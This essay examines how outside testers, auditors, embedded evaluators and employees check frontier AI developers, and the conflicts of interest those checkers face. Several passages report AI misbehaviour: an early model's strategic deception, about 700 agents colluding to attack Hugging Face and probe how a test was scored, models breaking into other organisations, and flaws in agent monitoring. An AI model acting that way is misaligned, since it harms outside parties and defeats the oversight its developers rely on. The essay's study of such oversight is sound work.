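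The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that Hassabis sidesteps the charge of regulatory capture by exempting startups and academic models. This exemption answers Stigler's version of the charge but not the fear of weak rules. A body that relied on a few developers for its money and much of its expertise could become lenient without excluding anyone. The compulsory stage and a levy that companies couldn't withhold would both help. Tests before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier, such as agents that escape during training.

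The argument about speed applies less to some rules than to others. A legislature would be unwise to write a test for biological weapons into a statute, when an expert body could revise one every few months. But new models don't make it harder for a company to name the person who can stop a release, give notice before weakening a safeguard, or publish safety results by launch day. Lawmakers could require all three now and leave the technical thresholds to a body that doesn't sell AI.

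## Testers, auditors and employees as outside checks

A body that judges AI without selling it could build on existing work. A few dozen organisations around the world already evaluate AI systems from outside, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But developers still do most of the testing that the public hears about. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal.

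Third-party testers examine the model, while auditors check whether the company followed its own rules. Employees sometimes know things that neither group would think to ask about.

### Testing a model from outside

An outside tester may know more than the developer about a particular danger, such as pathogens, and has no product launch to protect. But the results apply mainly to the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn from such results how a model will behave elsewhere. He also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it.

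Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. Before OpenAI released Astra, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to an evaluation period of five business days, got four, and narrowed its assessment to fit the time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, blames the short deadlines on the companies' bargaining power, since an evaluator that refuses the terms gets no access.

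The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it too has relied on their cooperation to test unreleased models. It and its American counterpart tested Claude Opus 4 before the launch in May 2025, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*. Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research, a private evaluator, to assess an early version. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and Anthropic published the finding. So a developer will sometimes publish unfavorable findings from a tester it pays. This one was easier to publish than most because Anthropic could say that Apollo had tested the model before the final safeguards were in place.

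METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, did something closer to an accident investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) sets out the terms. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers.

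OpenAI used this work in its own report on the attack. But METR did not see that report before publication, and the agreed scope did not cover checking the report's claims, OpenAI's internal inquiry or its planned repairs.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, apart from what the report points out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's access improved because it complained. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the researchers back twice after they reported gaps in the data. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* still objected that METR had no access to the model behind most of the activity and had to rely on AI to read the transcripts. METR calls those AI readers "often-unreliable".

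METR writes in a footnote that it needs good working relationships with companies, that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions. The admission makes METR more believable than an evaluator that claims to feel no pressure, but it also gives readers reason to expect the published version to be somewhat gentler than the private one.

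Readers saw even less of the pilot review in which METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Such a review could help OpenAI make its monitoring safer, but it gave outsiders little basis for judging how safe the monitoring had become.

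METR was also cautious in a study of several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says it tried not to invite comparisons between them. A reader commented on the report that companies could leave the process at any time without anyone announcing it. If so, the published results may come disproportionately from companies that liked what the evaluators found.

### Checking the company instead of the model

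A test of a model can't establish whether its developer followed the rules. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an outsider compare what a company did with what its safety framework required. They treat whether the framework is good enough as a separate question.

Suppose a framework forbids releasing a dangerous model until a safety committee has approved its safeguards. A reviewer could confirm from an organisation chart that the committee exists and learn from internal procedures how it is supposed to work. The reviewer would have to interview the members to learn whether they saw the test results before they voted. Only technical records could show whether the safeguards were running on launch day.

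Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, evaluators, consultancies, security auditors and law firms for the job, and set out three versions of it:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluator | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Operational and technical records as well |
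| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has broken its rules | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |

Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a minimal review, yet the company could truthfully say that an independent firm had reviewed it. The review might also satisfy the White House accord's vague terms on audits.

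Homewood and colleagues expect a good review to improve compliance, because people work more carefully when they know an auditor is coming. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. A review could also reassure rivals.

The paper also acknowledges the risks of these reviews. A reviewer who misses a breach creates a false sense of security, and one who falsely reports a breach harms the company unfairly. Employees may censor themselves. Reviewers may leak secrets, and the paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The reviews could also cost more than a small developer can afford. METR, one of the organisations behind the paper, could gain work from the proposal because the paper lists it as a possible reviewer.

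Another of its authors, Miles Brundage, later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes auditing of frontier developers. AVERI proposes graded levels of assurance, from a short, limited review to continuous checks that could work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. Publishing the grade would let readers know whether an audit was closer to a four-day visit or a year of inspection.

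### Evaluators with a desk at the company

The pledge Amodei and Altman made in September 2026 sounded more ambitious than any of these reviews. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company with the kind of access employees have, so they could follow a model through training and talk to the people making decisions. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work.

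On 15 October Anthropic announced a second arrangement, with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

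These terms seem to be the result of hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since the details that explain a risk can also help a competitor build the model.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of keeping inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The daily access may well be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, unlike bank inspectors, whom the bank can't send away.

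OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, describes the terms at length. The table compares three of the agreements with Anthropic's arrangements with METR and SecureBio.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
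| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
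| Goodfire at OpenAI | How training affects the inside of a model | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The fourth evaluator at OpenAI is METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo's team of six. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI presents them as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman promised.

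Under its terms, Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers will then at least know that something is missing, which they could not tell from the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring.

Anthropic has gone further on access and publication, but it is too early to judge the results. METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, dated 20 October and 5 November. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR was also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations, but *Updates* lists no report on them up to early November. An unflattering report on those incidents,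 published without heavy redaction, would be the best sign that the arrangement works.

### What employees know

People close to OpenAI's superalignment team revealed that it was short of computing power, which an auditor with a checklist might never have asked about. Employees can be the best check on a safety plan, but they may face serious consequences for speaking out.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who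 raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning employees from criticizing them over risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies to protect people who go public after other channels have failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal acts, and that much of what worried them was legal.

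Some of this has since changed. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators.

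In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly or told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

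Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company does need to stop staff from giving away its secrets. But the effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If that fear is widespread, embedded evaluators will learn much less from the staff they are allowed to interview.

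Former employees can speak more freely. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, wrote a year later that the public deserves more than a company's word that it has dealt with a danger. OpenAI had said it had mitigated serious mental health problems among ChatGPT's users, and Adler asked it to publish figures showing whether those problems had become less common. A reader can act on that kind of criticism without trusting Adler, because the figures would show whether OpenAI's claim was true.

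Ilya Sutskever gave a sworn deposition in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control. He confirmed that in 2023, before OpenAI's independent directors removed Altman, he had written them a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". But he also testified that he had relied heavily on what another executive, Mira Murati, told him, and that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

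His testimony concerns how far the directors could trust the chief executive, and only indirectly whether OpenAI kept its safety promises. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said more specifically in a 2024 interview, though not under oath, that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. After a law firm reviewed the episode, OpenAI said that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. Whoever is right, a board can't oversee a safety plan if it relies on the chief executive to report whether staff are following the plan.

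People who leave and speak out are not a representative sample of staff, because those who think a company is careful have less reason to resign, and those who resign for other reasons rarely get press coverage. But staff who stay have a conflict of interest too. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

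Most employees who keep quiet are probably more worried about forfeiting shares than about lowering the share price. In a hypothetical case, an employee holds $5 million of shares and her warning lowers the price by 1%, so she loses $50,000. If the company also dismisses her, and she forfeits another $3 million of shares that she would have received only by staying, that loss is sixty times as large. Because refusing to sign was costly for Kokotajlo, his refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though not that his predictions were correct.

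### The checkers' own conflicts

Evaluators also have conflicts of interest, and the most serious is their need for access. METR can't study an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. It has disclosed that this work and its free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". According to NPR, METR said in the same report that it decides on its own research methods.

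Evaluators disagree about whether to accept fees from AI companies. METR says it has not accepted payment from them, though it uses a significant amount of free computing. It spent about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits on the Hugging Face investigation. That is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in donations it secured over six months in 2026, so the credits probably matter less to METR than the access.

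Apollo Research generally charges the market rate, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a healthy industry of evaluators needs proper pay. It refuses fees that depend on the result and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but Apollo still depends, like the auditors in Gujarat, on clients who can hire someone else.

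Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest among the evaluators. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group that helps sell Anthropic's products to other firms. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to press releases that don't mention it.

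Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She said she had been one of its most openly critical employees. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. It says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise to do the work will probably have come into contact with the companies.

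Donors may have stakes in the companies too. In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund foundations that support METR. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not verified it. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's list of its main supporters includes neither foundation, though the list is incomplete.

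A better documented link is that METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. This is a real conflict, but a weak one unless the donor can influence what METR writes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have also attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. That bias would make evaluators too harsh on the companies, rather than too lenient as the financial ties would.

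Outside testers' conflicts of interest will probably grow. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will strongly influence where employees donate. METR once accepted donations, within limits, from individual employees of AI companies, and Barnes conceded at the time, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses these donations, but its stated rule would still allow one from a former employee who had become rich from Anthropic shares.

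None of these ties shows that an evaluator has softened a finding for money, but they matter because readers often have to take the evaluator's word. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence in that section of its February Risk Report. METR had seen some of that evidence.

### Who appoints the inspector

The designs on offer differ in how many of the developer's four roles they take away.

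| Design | Who writes and amends the standard | Who checks | Who decides on a release | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | The company | The company, and a checker it can replace | The company | The checker wants the next contract |
| A pooled fund assigns and pays | The company | A checker the company can't choose or drop | The company | The company limits access or ignores the findings |
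| A state inspector | The state, if the law says so | An inspector with a legal right of entry | The state, if the inspector can stop a release | The inspector lacks expertise, or the industry captures the agency |

Under the first design, the company keeps all four roles and only adds a second opinion. That is still useful, as METR's work at OpenAI shows. METR's position at Anthropic is slightly better because donors pay for it, but Anthropic chose METR and can decline to renew the arrangement.

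A pooled fund, like the one in Gujarat, takes away much of the company's control over testing. AI developers could pay a compulsory levy into such a fund, which would pick the evaluator for each model. But there are few qualified evaluators, so the same ones would repeatedly test the same companies' models. The fund would also need a legal right of access to be of much use. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

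Only a state inspector could take over all four roles, and only if lawmakers granted the necessary powers. If an inspector could enter the building but not stop a launch, the developer would still decide whether to go ahead. The state would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, and officials who hoped to work for a developer later might treat it leniently. In one workable compromise, private evaluators would do the technical work, while a public agency would choose them, guarantee their access and act on their findings.

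Evaluations by a public agency would also help employees. A researcher at OpenAI who tells a METR evaluator that managers skipped a safeguard has to hope her employer sees this as collaboration and not as a leak. If the evaluator worked for the attorney general, SB 53 would probably protect the researcher.
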